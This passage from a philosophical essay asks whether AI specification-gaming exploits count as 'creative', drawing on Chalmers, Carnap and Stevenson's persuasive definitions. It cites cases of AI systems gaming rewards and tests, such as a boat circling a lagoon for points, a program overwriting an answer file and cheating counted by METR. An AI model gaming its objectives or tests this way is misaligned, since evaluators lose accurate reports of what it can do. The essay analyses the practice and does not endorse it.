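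According to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal implies that we should declare it over. Declaring this dispute over would be hasty, because disputes about words can matter, as Chalmers himself says, for instance in contracts. If a company offers a prize for the most creative solution to a problem and someone enters an exploit, the organizers have to decide what the rules mean by "creative", even if they know everything about the entry. Words also matter when they have strong connotations. Whether a community counts an act as torture may greatly affect people's attitudes to it, even if a philosopher can easily distinguish two senses of "torture". "Creative" has a milder effect of the same kind, because it is usually a compliment.

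### What a definition of creativity is for

Chalmers suggests that people should ask what they need a concept to do, and then look for whatever does it, instead of asking what a thing really is. Psychologists, people who evaluate software, and people who give credit need different things from a definition of creativity.

The philosopher Dustin Stokes argues that value doesn't help psychologists explain how people come up with ideas, just as learning that a carburetor is useful doesn't explain how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that value can be a requirement for creativity without being informative. Bachelors have to be men, for example, though saying so explains nothing about them. This reply is fair for a descriptive definition but less persuasive for an explication, which Carnap expected to be fruitful.

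The choice of standard can also change what psychologists find. Colin's example is the long argument over whether mental illness goes with creativity. An illness may make people less effective at achieving their own goals, but it may also lead them to explore where others don't, and so make them more likely to find something valuable to the community. Researchers who judge effectiveness by the person's own goals could find that illness reduces creativity, while researchers who judge it by the community's goals could find the opposite. Both could be right about their own data, and their findings would conflict only if they didn't say which standard they had used.

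People who evaluate software often want to know whether it solved their problem, so creative₂ is the natural choice. It works only if somebody knows what the designers wanted. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists 18 ambiguities that an audit found in the written policies of a test for AI agents, 16 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. It classes 17 as loopholes, meaning that the expected answer rests on one of several valid readings of the policy. An agent that acts on another valid reading fails the test. Evaluators can fix this by tightening the policy or accepting more than one answer. In the remaining case, no reading of the policy allows the expected answer, so an agent that refuses to give it is correct. An evaluator who dismissed all these failures as exploits would be blaming the agents for mistakes in the test.

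Creative₁ is more useful to someone comparing search algorithms, because it records what each one found under the rules as written. An evaluator can easily report both senses, and neither has to be the only meaning of "creative".

Stokes argues that a creative thing must come from someone's intention, because "creative" is a term of praise and people don't deserve praise for accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same reasoning seems to require value, since worthless things don't deserve praise either. If we call things creative to give credit, the boat's route earns little credit no matter who judges its value, because probably nobody intended it. By contrast, someone paid to look for loopholes in a benchmark could earn credit for finding one, possibly first from the benchmark's owners.

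### Persuading by definition

A defender of the value criterion could accept all this and say that the definition was always a choice, and a good one. People who hear a system called creative usually assume that it did something worthwhile. If researchers use the word for exploits, they may mislead the public and make a fault in the objective sound like an achievement. They can call exploits "original" or "unexpected" instead. This is a reasonable explication because it keeps "creative" as a compliment and gives engineers a short way to say that a new solution also worked.

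Critics may suspect that the defender is persuading people rather than clarifying anything. The philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term *persuasive definition* in 1938, and *Persuasive Definition*, a page from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes his account. Someone gives a persuasive definition when they change the meaning of a familiar, vague and emotionally charged word but keep its emotional charge, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In Stevenson's example, one person says that a friend lacks culture, citing his poor education and clumsy conversation. Another replies that the friend has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and therefore has a deeper culture than many better-educated people.

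The word "creative" can be treated the same way. A company could define it as scoring highly in new ways and call its system creative, and listeners would admire the system as they admire painters and inventors. People who refuse to call exploits creative can do this too. If they include the designer's wishes in the definition without saying so, listeners may conclude that the search itself was dull, when they have learned only that the designers didn't like the result. Leslie Allan, discussing Stevenson, describes persuasive definitions as attempts to prove a speaker's normative convictions "true by definition". The phrase fits the mistake people make when they offer "uncreative by definition" instead of a reason for disliking exploits.

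ICAR criticizes Stevenson for treating only one of the two friends as a persuader, when the first speaker also used a definition, the traditional one, to exclude someone. It compares a teacher who marks schoolwork by its content with a parent who wants marks for effort because their son has worked all weekend. The parent's definition helps the son, but the parent also has an educational point. So showing that a definition helps its author's side isn't enough to reject it, because every definition in this dispute helps somebody.

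A better sign of a persuasive definition is that its author designed it for one case and won't apply it to others. Suppose a client asks an architect for a plain office, and the architect produces an astonishing design that the client hates. Someone who calls the boat uncreative because it failed the people who set its task should also call the architect uncreative. If the boat is creative because it scored well, then so is the first program to overwrite an answer file. Anyone who rejects these results needs a different definition or an explanation of how the cases differ.

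Peter Strawson objected more generally to explication, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that a problem may disappear when people state it precisely, if it arose only from vague language. Whether the lagoon route is creative seems partly to be such a problem, because the answer is usually obvious once somebody has named a standard of value. Strawson's objection has more force against a definition of "creative" that leaves out praise, because people who ask whether an exploit is creative often want to know whether they should admire it.

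### Disagreements that survive

People who agree on a definition, and on all the facts about an exploit, can still disagree about what to do with it:

- **Whether to publish it.** A description of a benchmark exploit helps other evaluators close the same gap, but it also shows people how to inflate their scores before anyone has closed it.
- **Whether to go on rewarding it.** A team comparing search algorithms may be happy to leave the points for the lagoon in place. A team that wants to race boats has to change them.
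- **Whether to remove it.** Patching takes work and may lead to another exploit, as it did with the StarCraft II agents. Some players also enjoy glitches and would rather keep them.
- **Whether to change the intention instead.** Batra's team could decide that it likes robots that glide on their hips, and evaluators can add a second acceptable answer to a test.
- **What it shows about the system.** METR had to decide how to count cheating before it could estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and calling the cheating creative wouldn't have helped it to choose.
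- **Who is responsible for any harm.** The physicists who ran the tokamak would have had a broken reactor to deal with, whatever they thought of the controller's ingenuity.

Two engineers who both think an exploit is brilliant may disagree about all of these, and a third who thinks it is worthless may agree with one of the first two about what to do next.
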